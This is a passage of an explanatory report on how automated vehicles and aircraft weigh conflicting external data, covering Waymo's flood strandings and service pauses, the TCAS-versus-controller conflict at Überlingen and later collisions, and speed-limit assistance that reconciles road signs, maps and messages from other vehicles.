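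The National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Statement* (2026), issued at 2:48 pm that day, kept a warning in force until 5 pm and reported 2 to 3 inches of rain and a swift-water rescue at 2:10 pm. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* counts two flash flood warnings in the San Antonio area that day. Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* says the car was lost at night, so the afternoon warning may have expired by then. Even so, Waymo had good reason to expect flooded roads, and the car had detected the water itself. It wrongly kept going because its software let it continue into water that might be too deep.

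The resulting recall covered 3,791 driving systems. Waymo owns all the cars and had changed their operating limits on the day of the incident, so none went back to a workshop. It used weather controls and new map data to keep cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. These changes limited where and when the cars drove, but the defect was in how a car responded to water it had already detected. Waymo was still developing a final remedy. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator, NHTSA, told the company to file an amended report describing that remedy.

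The interim remedy made a dangerous encounter less likely, but only if Waymo could predict where and when the roads would flood. The filing describes no change to what a car would do if the prediction failed.

### Why cars judge water depth poorly

A car braking gently from 40 mph, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 53 metres to stop, so it has to recognise dangerous water from at least that far away. A sensor mounted 2 metres above a level road views water 50 metres ahead at an angle of only about 2 degrees. At this angle, still water reflects more than three-quarters of the light that strikes it, so a camera records mainly a reflection of the sky and buildings, and little light from the road underneath.

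Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, has a similar difficulty. Most of each pulse bounces off the water and away from the car. Rain roughens the surface, which can then reflect some light back, but this reflection shows only the water's position and not its depth. Mud in the water makes the road underneath even harder to detect.

Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told WSB-TV (2026) that cars generally lack the equipment to measure the depth of a puddle and usually have trouble estimating it. He added that water can scatter laser light and briefly disrupt the car's perception. Chou, who often uses Waymo, expects the company to solve these problems and notes that people are also bad at judging depth.

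A car could estimate depth indirectly. Still water is level, so if a map shows that the road dips 60 cm below the water's edge, the water at the lowest point is about 60 cm deep. A camera can also show how far the water comes up the wheels of vehicles ahead. Neither method is safe on its own, because floodwater may be flowing, and AccuWeather warns that shallow-looking water can hide stalled vehicles or washed-out pavement.

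When the depth is uncertain, stopping short of the water is usually the better choice, since driving on by mistake can wreck the car and endanger its passengers. But stopping in a live traffic lane creates its own hazard. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raises this problem about Waymo's cars during a San Francisco power cut.

### Atlanta, before the warning

Waymo's new restrictions had been in place for a month when a storm stalled over Atlanta on 20 May. The timeline comes from the weather service's bulletins and local news coverage, mainly FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta flash flood warning*.

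| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:49 pm | FOX 5 reports a strong, nearly stationary thunderstorm over the city |
| 5:16 pm | The National Weather Service issues a flash flood warning |
| Just before 5:30 pm | Flooding closes the interstate through the city centre |
| 5:48 pm | The weather service confirms flooding, citing broadcast media |
| 6:23 pm | FOX 5 reports that some of the water has receded |
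| 11:15 pm | Scheduled end of the warning |

Fire officials found an empty Waymo in a flooded street in the North Avenue area, according to The Watchers (2026). In FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the company says the car got stuck before the weather service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's own internal triggers had taken effect.

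That account is right only if the car entered the water before 5:16 pm. Waymo's statement, as the station reports it, gives no time, so the claim rests on the company's word alone. It is plausible because the National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning* (2026) records that 1 to 1.5 inches of rain had already fallen when it was issued, and the interstate closed less than 15 minutes later.

The late warning may not explain why another car, carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), got stuck three times. It first entered a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety, and a remote worker had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stayed there for 5 to 10 minutes. It then got stuck under a bridge, where a remote worker again reversed it out.

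Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, and she finished it in another car with a human driver. Unless she set out before about 2:45 pm, she was still travelling when the weather service issued its warning at 5:16 pm. At least one of the later stops may therefore have happened after the warning, although the newspaper gives no times for them. Waymo told the newspaper that only one car in the city needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were delayed. Waymo is also the only source for those figures.

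Waymo calls official alerts "just one of the inputs" in its weather monitoring, which weakens the late warning as an excuse, because the other inputs were supposed to cover such a gap. The 4:49 pm report, for instance, came 27 minutes before the flood warning. Pausing for every slow, strong thunderstorm might have kept Waymo's cars out of the water, but it would also have stopped service during many storms that caused no flooding. FOX 5 listed three other strong thunderstorms in northern Georgia that evening, one of them nearly stationary, and its reports on them didn't mention flooding.

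A weather trigger would not help with a burst water main, so a car could rely only on its own sensors and any reports from people or vehicles nearby. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond in that situation and got no answer.

### What the absence of a warning means

The absence of a warning isn't a measurement of safe conditions. A meteorologist may not have looked yet, or may have judged the risk too low for a warning across a whole district. Bayes' rule, which earlier gave the probability that a particular sensor was faulty, also shows how much reassurance the lack of a warning should give:

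P(flood | no warning) = P(no warning | flood) × P(flood) / P(no warning)

Suppose a low stretch of road has a 5% chance of being under water during a heavy storm, and that no warning is in force on 90% of the occasions when the road is clear. If warnings arrive before 60% of floods, the lack of one lowers the chance of a flood from 5% to about 2.3%. In a storm so sudden that warnings come first only 10% of the time, the chance stays at 5%. The car has then learned nothing from the lack of a warning. (All these figures are assumptions.)

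An official flood warning is useful for keeping a car out of a district, but the car shouldn't treat the absence of a warning as permission to enter. The same applies after a warning expires, because the water may still be there. A car that measures exceptionally heavy rain should start from a higher estimate of the chance of flooding, whether or not the district is under a warning.

A warning also gives little information about an individual street, a form of representativeness error. The corner points listed in the Atlanta bulletin enclose about 53 square miles. The San Antonio warning covered about 560 square miles, more than nine times Waymo's 60-square-mile service area there. Even a report for the exact street might have been too coarse under the bridge in Atlanta. Knudsen saw cars moving more easily through the left lane, where the water was lower, while her taxi took the right lane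 and got stuck.

The bulletin's main evidence was radar, which estimates how much rain is falling but can't show whether the drains are working. In Atlanta, debris had clogged some drains. The National Weather Service's statement at 5:48 pm relied on news reports to establish that the roads had flooded. The agency put the rainfall by then at 2 to 3 inches.

Waymo had dealt with a similar problem with fog. In 2021, its *A fog blog* described cars with extra instruments that measured visibility in metres. At 500 metres it looks very foggy, while at 1,300 metres it doesn't look foggy at all. Waymo used the results to train its ordinary sensors to recognise local weather so that the car could adjust its driving.

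The following year, Waymo's *What's in the forecast* explained why official weather stations were not enough. Most are at airports, and conditions at San Francisco's airport can differ greatly from those in the nearby Sunset district. Another station stands on a mountain at 3,553 feet, above most of the region's clouds, and can't detect what lies below. Waymo therefore combined readings from its cars into a fog map. It also claimed that its cars could detect drizzle that the local weather radar missed. The posts give no error figures for these measurements, so the only support for their accuracy is Waymo's own claim.

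A fleet can map fog more easily than floodwater from its cars' reports. A car can usually measure fog while driving through it, and nearby cars are likely to meet similar conditions. Floodwater may fill a dip in one street and leave the next street dry, and the first car to find it may get stuck. That car's report could still keep the rest of the fleet off that street. This kind of mapping works best with many cars on the road, so a company that withdraws cars before a storm loses some of its information about the streets.

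### The cost of a pause

After the Atlanta floods, Waymo began pausing service based on forecasts. CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities* reports that by 22 May the company had extended the suspension to Texas "out of an abundance of caution". AccuWeather lists six affected cities, including Nashville. Texas Public Radio had expected service in San Antonio to return in the week after 10 May, but Claims Journal (2026) still described it as paused on 22 May, more than a month after Waymo lost the car.

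Shorter pauses also drew criticism. When service returned in Atlanta, the injury lawyer Amy Witherite told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the decision was premature and that companies should first have to demonstrate safe driving in bad weather. Her work means she isn't neutral, but her demand addresses a real gap, because a change in the forecast doesn't show that a car has become any better at handling water.

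In San Francisco that November, Waymo paused service too late in one storm and withdrew all its taxis before the next. On 18 November, 2.31 inches of rain fell on the city centre, the most for that date since 1918 and close to the average for the whole month. Around 11 am, Waymo announced in its app that it was pausing service. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one car blocking a flooded intersection and another disabled on a flooded road that morning.

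San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, counted at least five stranded cars, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, waited in a flooded intersection while other drivers honked. Waymo staff needed half an hour to move her car to the right-hand lane by remote control.

Waymo said it had tracked this storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars in service. If so, a lack of notice can't explain the strandings. Cutting the fleet reduces the number of cars likely to get stuck, but not the risk to each car still in service. If each car has a 1% chance of getting stranded in floodwater, 500 cars would produce five strandings on average and 250 would produce two or three, but a passenger's risk would be 1% in both cases. Sending fewer cars through flood-prone underpasses would reduce that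 risk, provided Waymo knew which ones to avoid.

Five days later, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 am, before the expected flooding. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* reports that the company had discussed the forecasts with the city for several days. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) attributes the pause to forecasts of heavy rain, public safety advisories and king tides, the highest tides of the year.

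By then, the forecast rain and wind had weakened, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*. The tides remained a threat because they can flood low streets near the waterfront with little or no rain. A trigger based only on rainfall would have missed them. The Straits Times' *‘King tide’ waves batter California coast, soaking San Francisco* (2026) reports that San Francisco recorded its highest November water levels in more than 40 years on 24 November. Parts of the city flooded, but the feared mass disruption to holiday travel didn't happen.

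Some waterfront roads were probably unsafe, but much of the hilly city may have been passable, and if so, the pause was a false stop there. Tides are predictable, so Waymo could have avoided the low streets around high tide and kept serving the rest, at least while the rain stayed moderate. But it also had a reason to pause that was unrelated to its cars' abilities, because the city had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel and Waymo said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews.

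Nobody can count how many cars would have got stuck that week if they had been on the road. An unnecessary pause leaves no evidence comparable to the videos and news reports of a stranded taxi. The company may therefore learn more from the times it wrongly kept driving than from the times it wrongly paused, and set its triggers for pausing too broadly. To correct for this, the company could, after each pause, check which streets flooded and compare them with the area that lost service.

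## Who decides when air traffic control contradicts an on-board collision alert?

When two airliners are about to collide, a crew may get contradictory instructions from air traffic control and on-board equipment at the same time, with about half a minute to act. International rules now require the crew to follow the on-board command, but the rules became clear on this point only after a collision in 2002 that killed 71 people.

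A controller's order and an on-board command are both instructions rather than measurements, so they can conflict even when the measurements behind them agree. The controller bases the order on radar, an outside measurement, and on a plan for all the traffic in the area. The on-board system calculates its command from the aircraft's own sensors.

### How the on-board system works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. The replies give TCAS the other aircraft's distance and altitude, and changes between replies show how fast it is closing, climbing or descending. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German investigators' account of the 2002 collision, the system recalculates every second how long remains until the two aircraft are closest. In simplified form:

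time left ≈ distance / closing speed

Above 20,000 ft, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" when another aircraft is less than 48 seconds from its closest approach, so that the crew can look for it and prepare. If the two aircraft are still on course to pass too close at 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to change or limit vertical speed. In the 2002 collision, TCAS issued these commands when the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, or about 36 seconds apart at that speed.

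An ordinary climb or descend command calls for 1,500 ft per minute, and the pilot should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS never commands a turn. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-26-02*, on a 2025 collision near Washington, explains that TCAS can't measure bearing precisely enough to determine which way the other aircraft is heading, so it would have a poor basis for choosing a turn.

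### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late in the evening, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 ft on paths that crossed at right angles near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years.

The controller was also guiding a delayed airliner from a second workstation. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from his screens and cut his direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning about the two aircraft roughly two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

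| Seconds left | Zurich controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | Begins ordering the Tupolev down to 35,000 ft | | |
| 36 | Finishes the order | Crew begins to descend as TCAS issues a climb command | TCAS issues a descend command |
| 33 | | Co-pilot points out the climb command | Crew has begun to descend |
| 29 | Repeats the order | Crew acknowledges it | |
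| 22 | | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | Does not hear the Boeing's report | | Crew reports a TCAS descent |
| 8 | | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

When the Tupolev's co-pilot mentioned the climb command, the instructor in charge of the flight replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls seems to have hesitated. Six seconds after the climb command, he pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped getting steeper. The controller repeated his order a second later, and the pilot soon pushed the column forward again. The controller also said the other aircraft was to the right, although it was to the left.

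The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not given his order first. They may therefore have obeyed him because his message began seven seconds before the TCAS climb command.

Radar and TCAS both showed two aircraft at 36,000 ft on converging paths, so the consistency test described earlier would have found nothing wrong. The controller's and TCAS's instructions differed only over which aircraft should descend, and either solution would have worked alone. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 ft before the impact, so it would have passed safely below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The BFU concludes that the controller's order, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had followed TCAS from the start, the aircraft would have moved roughly 700 ft each, in opposite directions.

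TCAS can reverse a command if a crew goes the wrong way. To prevent repeated reversals, the version on these aircraft could reverse a command only if they were already more than 100 ft apart in the new direction. Both were descending at nearly the same rate and never met the conditions for a reversal.

### The warning from Japan

A similar conflict had nearly caused two Japan Airlines aircraft to collide 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001. Flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard, was climbing towards the path of flight 958, a DC-10. According to Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller noticed the danger but ordered the 747, rather than the DC-10, to descend.

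TCAS then issued a climb command to the 747 and a descend command to the DC-10. The DC-10's crew followed theirs, but the 747's captain kept descending. According to EUROCONTROL (2022), he believed the controller had taken the whole traffic situation into account. The belief was reasonable given how controllers work, but this controller had given the order to descend to the wrong flight.

Fullbrook (2002) puts the distance between the aircraft at 10 m, although other accounts give a larger one. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* credits the 747's crew with preventing the collision, while Fullbrook credits the DC-10's pilot. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) reports that 88 passengers and 12 crew members were injured on the 747. It also reports that the 747's pilot kept descending despite the climb command, so the problem was public knowledge a year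 before the Überlingen collision. Fullbrook reported after that collision that Japanese investigators wanted international rules to put TCAS above the controller.

### What the rules said before and after

Before July 2002, ICAO's provisions did not make clear whether crews should follow the controller or TCAS. Its procedures for flight crews stated that nothing in them should prevent pilots from "exercising their best judgement and full authority" to resolve a traffic conflict. Another document warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command, but it consisted mainly of technical specifications. BFU found no ICAO procedure for when a TCAS command conflicted with a controller's order.

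European training guidance told pilots to follow TCAS when air traffic control contradicted it, but the guidance was not legally binding on either airline in the Überlingen collision. The Tupolev's manual was contradictory, since one passage prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS and another described obeying air traffic control and keeping a visual lookout as the most important means of avoiding a collision. A Russian rule for converging aircraft also told a pilot who saw traffic on the left to descend. The Tupolev did descend, but BFU does not list this rule among the causes.

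In October 2002, BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS commands, whether a contrary instruction from air traffic control came before, during or after the command. ICAO has since changed its provisions. According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, the present rule requires crews to follow the command "even if there is a conflict" with air traffic control's instruction. They must also notify the controller immediately if this means departing from their clearance, and return to the assigned altitude once TCAS indicates that the traffic conflict is over.

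Under IATA's guidance, crews must also follow their own company's procedures, which "may differ". This qualification is awkward because the Tupolev's manual was one of the documents that gave the controller's instructions priority over the on-board alert.

Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the rules also bar the controller from trying to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the clearance. This depends on the controller hearing the first report. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their manoeuvre 23 seconds after the TCAS command, partly because the frequency was busy, and the controller was listening to another aircraft at the time. BFU recommended that ICAO develop an automatic link to show TCAS commands to controllers.

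### Why the on-board command takes priority

The on-board system uses fresher information than the controller does. In Zurich, the radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, while TCAS recalculated the danger every second. Twenty seconds before the collision, the radar showed the Boeing 100 ft below its assigned altitude, which was within normal tolerance. The descent first became apparent at the next update, with 8 seconds left.

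Pilots and controllers also have too little time to settle a disagreement by radio. The controller's first order at Überlingen took almost eight seconds to say. The Nantes crew with the wrong altimeter setting needed almost 30 seconds of radio exchanges to understand the problem, more than half the time TCAS allows.

The need for coordination is the strongest reason for a fixed rule. When a visibility report conflicted with a camera, or one altimeter with another, the aircraft could usually choose the more cautious action. But climbing is no more cautious than descending when the other aircraft may also climb. A crew that ignores its TCAS command also endangers the other aircraft, because the two commands are coordinated on the assumption that both crews will comply. The Boeing's pilots were killed even though they followed their command correctly.

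Coordination alone doesn't justify following TCAS over the controller, because a rule of always following the controller would also coordinate the aircraft, and might have worked at Überlingen. But that rule would give no protection when the controller has made a mistake, and TCAS commands usually come after normal separation has failed. A command therefore gives the pilot a new reason to doubt the controller's plan.

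That reason is weaker when TCAS gives unnecessary commands, which is fairly common in some situations. Suppose an aircraft is 1,500 ft below another and climbing at 3,000 ft per minute, fast enough to reach the other's altitude in 30 seconds. The controller has told its pilot to level off 1,000 ft below the other aircraft, and the pilot plans to do so in 10 seconds. TCAS detects the rapid climb but has no information about the plan to level off. The NTSB report says such encounters can still cause commands, despite improvements to the software.

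At cruising altitude, obeying an unnecessary command from the on-board alert usually moves the aircraft a few hundred feet and gives the controller some extra work, whereas ignoring a necessary one can kill everyone aboard both aircraft. This difference justifies a strict rule of obeying the alert at that altitude, even if many of its commands turn out to be unnecessary.

### Near the ground

TCAS stops issuing these commands when a descending aircraft is below 900 ft above the ground, or a climbing one is below 1,100 ft. On many approaches, authority to judge visibility passes to the pilots at about the same point. Designers chose these limits partly because early versions of TCAS reacted to aircraft waiting on the runway. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but the limits have not changed.

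On 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet's TCAS had announced "traffic, traffic" at a height of 448 ft. According to the NTSB's *Airplane Systems Presentation* (2026), this was about 20 seconds before the collision, and the system worked as designed. It could not command a climb at that height, and below 400 ft it would not have given the spoken warning either.

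The controller's own conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision. Six seconds later, he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. More than a minute earlier, when the jet was still 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five aircraft approaching in the dark, they had said they could see it, and he had let them keep clear of it by eye. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that a blocked transmission kept the crew from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet.

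The helicopter had no TCAS, so it could not have coordinated a manoeuvre, but its transponder was reporting its altitude, which would have been enough for the jet's system to issue a command if the jet had been higher. Some commands would be dangerous at that height, since a descent of 1,500 ft per minute from 448 ft reaches the ground in about 18 seconds. A climb is more practical, and IATA's guidance already recommends abandoning the landing when a climb command comes on approach. The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether the newer system due to replace TCAS could safely issue commands at lower altitudes.

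### How often crews comply

Pilots rarely receive collision-avoidance commands. EUROCONTROL used a year of radar data to measure how pilots responded to them. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports a sample of 1,176 commands lasting more than eight seconds, and Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, say it came from nine million flight hours. That is about one command per 7,700 hours. The Boeing captain at Überlingen had flown 851 hours in the previous year, and at that rate a pilot would get one about every nine years.

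Crews followed only 38% of the commands correctly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), states that in 34% of cases the aircraft manoeuvred in the opposite direction. EUROCONTROL found better compliance 12 seconds after the command, but crews still failed to fly almost a third of commands correctly.

FlightGlobal reports that compliance with climb and descend commands never exceeded 30%. About half of the pilots did not climb or descend fast enough, and up to 22% went the wrong way. The share who went the wrong way was higher across all commands combined, so crews must have done so more often with the milder commands, which only limit or reduce vertical speed.

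If both crews in a coordinated encounter responded independently at the overall rates, one would follow its command while the other did the opposite about 26% of the time (2 × 0.38 × 0.34). Collisions are far rarer, mainly because most of these aircraft would have missed each other anyway. EUROCONTROL said the study was "not well placed" to show whether poor compliance made flying less safe, although it assumed that a wrong response could fail to prevent a collision.

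Pilots report higher compliance than radar data show. In EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots, crews reported not following 15% of commands and responding in the opposite direction to 6%. Some pilots probably believe they complied when the radar data show their response was too weak. The most common reason for not following a command, at 45%, was that the crew could see the other aircraft.

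American guidance from 2001 let a crew disregard a command from the on-board system if they had definitely identified the aircraft that caused it and could ensure separation. This is reasonable in daylight with one other aircraft nearby. But at Überlingen the Tupolev's commander saw the Boeing almost a minute before they collided, and at Washington the helicopter crew thought they had the jet in sight before they hit it. The BFU considered it impossible for either crew at Überlingen to avoid the collision by eye, given the darkness and the closing speed.

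### Letting the aircraft fly the manoeuvre

Pilots normally switch off the autopilot and fly a TCAS command by hand. Airbus offers one function that lets the autopilot fly the command and another that aims to reduce the number of these commands in congested airspace. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that Airbus fitted automatic avoidance to its A380 and A350 partly because it feared pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly.

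Having the autopilot fly TCAS commands addresses both weak and opposite responses, and would have settled the argument in the Tupolev's cockpit if the crew had left the autopilot on. It also lets unnecessary commands affect the aircraft more directly. The rule that TCAS overrides the controller was written for pilots, but it carries over to software fairly easily because it specifies both the source to obey and the manoeuvre. The exceptions are harder to carry over, because the 2001 American guidance let pilots disregard a command that would endanger the flight, and an aircraft with no pilot would need its own test for that.

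ACAS X, the family of systems due to replace TCAS, is designed to make the commands more reliable. It uses a probabilistic model of how an encounter may develop, whereas TCAS applies fixed rules to the paths it predicts. ACAS X also uses the position and velocity that many aircraft broadcast by radio. It checks these broadcasts against transponder replies and can work from the replies alone if the broadcast is invalid. FAA studies using simulations based on real encounters found that the airliner version, ACAS Xa, improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%.

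No airline had ACAS Xa in service when the NTSB completed its Washington report, although the standard dates from 2018. The European Union did not accept it until March 2025, and the United States still had no rule requiring airlines to switch. The helicopter version, ACAS Xr, remained in development. The NTSB found that the two versions could have significantly reduced the risk of the Washington collision. For the jet, that benefit would probably depend partly on letting the system issue commands closer to the ground.

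ACAS Xu is the version for larger uncrewed aircraft, and ACAS sXu is for small drones. Both can command turns as well as climbs and descents, which suits aircraft that may not be able to climb at 1,500 ft per minute. Small drones often carry no transponder, and TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without one. An airliner's crew would get no alert about such a drone, so the drone would have to detect and avoid the airliner on its own. Even if an uncrewed aircraft coordinates with an airliner and follows every command exactly, a collision is still possible if the airliner's crew flies the wrong way.

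## What if the external data may be out of date or falsified?

A collision-avoidance system works with data about a second old. A car that looks up the speed limit in a digital map may be using months-old data, and the limit may have changed since. Someone can also falsify outside data. A date stamp can reveal old data, but falsified data may look current, so the two problems need different remedies.

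### When the map and the sign show different limits

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) shows drivers the current speed limit and, when they exceed it, either warns them or reduces engine power. The European Union has required it on every new car sold since July 2024. Manufacturers may have the system get the limit from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map with satellite positioning, or both.

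Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), a sign with a number on it should "always take precedence" if it contradicts the map. This differs from the weather cases because the car's sensor is reading an official statement that the road authority put up. The map is usually a company's copy of the same information, and probably an older one.

The rule gives precedence to the sign itself, not to the camera's reading of it. A camera may misread a number or detect a sign on an exit road, and the regulation counts a sign only if it applies to at least one lane of the car's own carriageway. A map can therefore still help the software decide whether a detected sign applies.

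The driver is always responsible for obeying the limit. The regulation calls ISA a "best-effort" system because signs can be missing, vandalised, manipulated or badly placed. When the system cannot determine a limit, it may display an assumed one with a question mark. This is a sensible way to show a driver that the figure is uncertain, but a driverless car still has to choose a speed. The regulation also lets ISA switch off while an automated system controls the speed, so its rule that signs take priority doesn't establish what a driverless car should do.

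To test sign recognition independently of the map, testers choose at least three numerical signs, including an electronic one, whose positions are not in the car's map. The car must show the right limit within 2 seconds of passing each sign (67 metres at 120 km/h). A second test covers 400 km of public roads, at least 15% of it in darkness. The displayed limit must be correct for 90% of the total distance and for 80% of the distance on each of three types of road.

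These requirements apply only to signs that are undamaged and uncovered, in weather that doesn't obscure them. Approval therefore gives little information about how the car performs when a sign is dirty, altered or hidden by snow.

Maps go out of date fairly quickly. Donkers (2025), presenting a Dutch pilot project, said that 10% of speed limits change each year. If the changes fall at random, an initially perfect map would be right for 90% of limits after one year without an update and for about 73% after three (0.9³). A car that relied on the map alone would soon fall below the required standard, and a camera can make up for this only where there is a sign to read. Manufacturers must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years, and must keep the system reliable for 14 years.

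### How often the displayed limit is wrong

Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses vehicles for insurers, drove three cars for just over 4,500 miles and recorded the speed limits they displayed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results by distance, as in the European test, and by the share of limit changes after which the display was correct.

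| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The two measures can differ widely because many errors are short. Suppose a 100 km route has 20 speed limit changes, and a car shows the wrong limit for 400 metres after five of them. The display is right for 98% of the distance, but immediately right after only 75% of the changes. The second figure is more relevant to safety because drivers most need the right limit when they enter a village or roadworks.

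When the Tesla showed the wrong limit, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW was wrong less often but by more. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports that all three cars displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including 5 mph and 100 mph. If the car's cruise control follows such a reading, it may brake or accelerate sharply. Thatcham wants manufacturers to filter out impossible values. Such a filter would be easy to add and would catch a reading of 100 mph, but it would miss a reading of 60 mph on a 30 mph road because 60 is a real limit elsewhere.

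Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that drivers turn ISA off because of these errors, and that the pass mark should probably be 90% of limit changes. Only the BMW would have passed. Three cars are too few to represent the market, but they show that a car can meet the distance standard and still be wrong after a quarter of limit changes.

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, has begun to take account of this. Its draft scoring scheme (Euro NCAP, 2024) gave separate points for exceeding 80% on each measure, and the MG would have missed the points for limit changes. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Euro NCAP's new road tests will cover about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries.

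### Traffic rules as official data

Maps could be more current if authorities published their traffic rules as data. *Digital twin use cases* (Soni, Reshad and Kotilainen, 2025), a report for Europe's national road directors, describes a standard under development called Management of Electronic Traffic Regulations (METR). It is meant to combine permanent rules, taken from legal orders, with temporary ones from traffic control centres. Road operators who took part in the research listed speed limits among their top priorities.

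The report still predicts that physical signs will be essential for the foreseeable future. People will keep driving alongside automated cars, detailed maps don't cover every road, and the digital standards are unfinished. Some local authorities are also far from ready. According to Donkers, a field test in Dutch municipalities found that they had no up-to-date digital map of speed limits and no experience exchanging such data with other organisations.

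In Britain, a local speed limit or parking ban is usually based on a traffic regulation order, which is generally a paper document. The government's guidance page, *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service*, says the digital version is "not a legal document" but an extract from the order. The Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* says the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the minister to require authorities to supply this information in a set format. But detailed regulations were still awaited on 29 September 2026, according to AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*. AppyWay sells software to councils, so it benefits if they prepare early.

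One restriction can therefore exist as a legal order, a digital extract and a sign, and the three may not match. Engineers writing in Highways Magazine give the example of double yellow lines. A paper order describes their position using fixed points and measurements. If someone repaints the lines a few metres away, a correct digital copy of the order will not match the markings on the road.

The law generally favours what a driver can see. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires road users to obey signs even if they appear to contradict other traffic regulations. In Britain the order creates the speed limit, but on a road without street lighting, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 generally prevents a court from convicting a driver of exceeding it unless signs show the limit. The digital extract is the easiest version for a car to download, but it has the weakest legal standing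 of the three.

van de Sluis, Altgassen and Schackmann, in *Quality and Trust Indicators of Digital Road Infrastructure Data*, propose adding a third source to the camera and the map. This is a message that a road operator sends to nearby vehicles with the limit for each lane. Their software compares the three values and looks for two that agree. It also takes the type of road into account, so it would doubt a camera that reported a 30 km/h sign on a motorway. Each source has a trust score as well, which depends on its past behaviour and recovers only after it has worked correctly for some time.

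A two-out-of-three vote can fail when two of the sources share the same error. If the map and the road operator's message both come from the same old record, they will outvote a camera that has correctly read a new sign at roadworks. That would also conflict with the European rule that a numerical sign takes priority. The software can weight the sources according to circumstances, which could prevent this if it can tell where each value came from. The researchers planned road tests near Eindhoven, but their paper gives only expected benefits, not measured accuracy.

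### Messages from other vehicles

Other vehicles can supply much fresher information than a map. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025) simulated cars that sent one another lists of detected objects. The study covers only messages between vehicles, not those from roadside equipment.

The simulated road was a 5 km highway with two lanes in each direction and 60 vehicles per kilometre. Each car had five sensors with a range of 200 metres, which could not detect anything behind another vehicle. Cars with radios sent their object lists ten times a second, although some messages were lost. The receiving car matched reports of the same object and merged them by covariance intersection, which combines readings that may share errors. The researchers ran more than 1,000 10-second simulations, varying the share of cars with radios from none to all.

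They also varied the errors in the messages. With accurate sensors, the typical error in an object's position was 10 cm at 100 metres, and with poor ones it was about 5 metres. The sending car's satellite position had a typical error of either 0.5 or 2 metres, which shifted every object in its list.

The messages helped most with distant vehicles. Without them, detection was fairly good at short range but fell quickly with distance. When errors were small and 30% of cars sent messages, the receiving car detected over 88% of vehicles up to 300 metres away. When 50% did, it detected more than 97%. Poor sensors reduced average detection by 10% to 24%, and it was only about 80% even when every car had a radio. The larger satellite error reduced detection by only about 2%.

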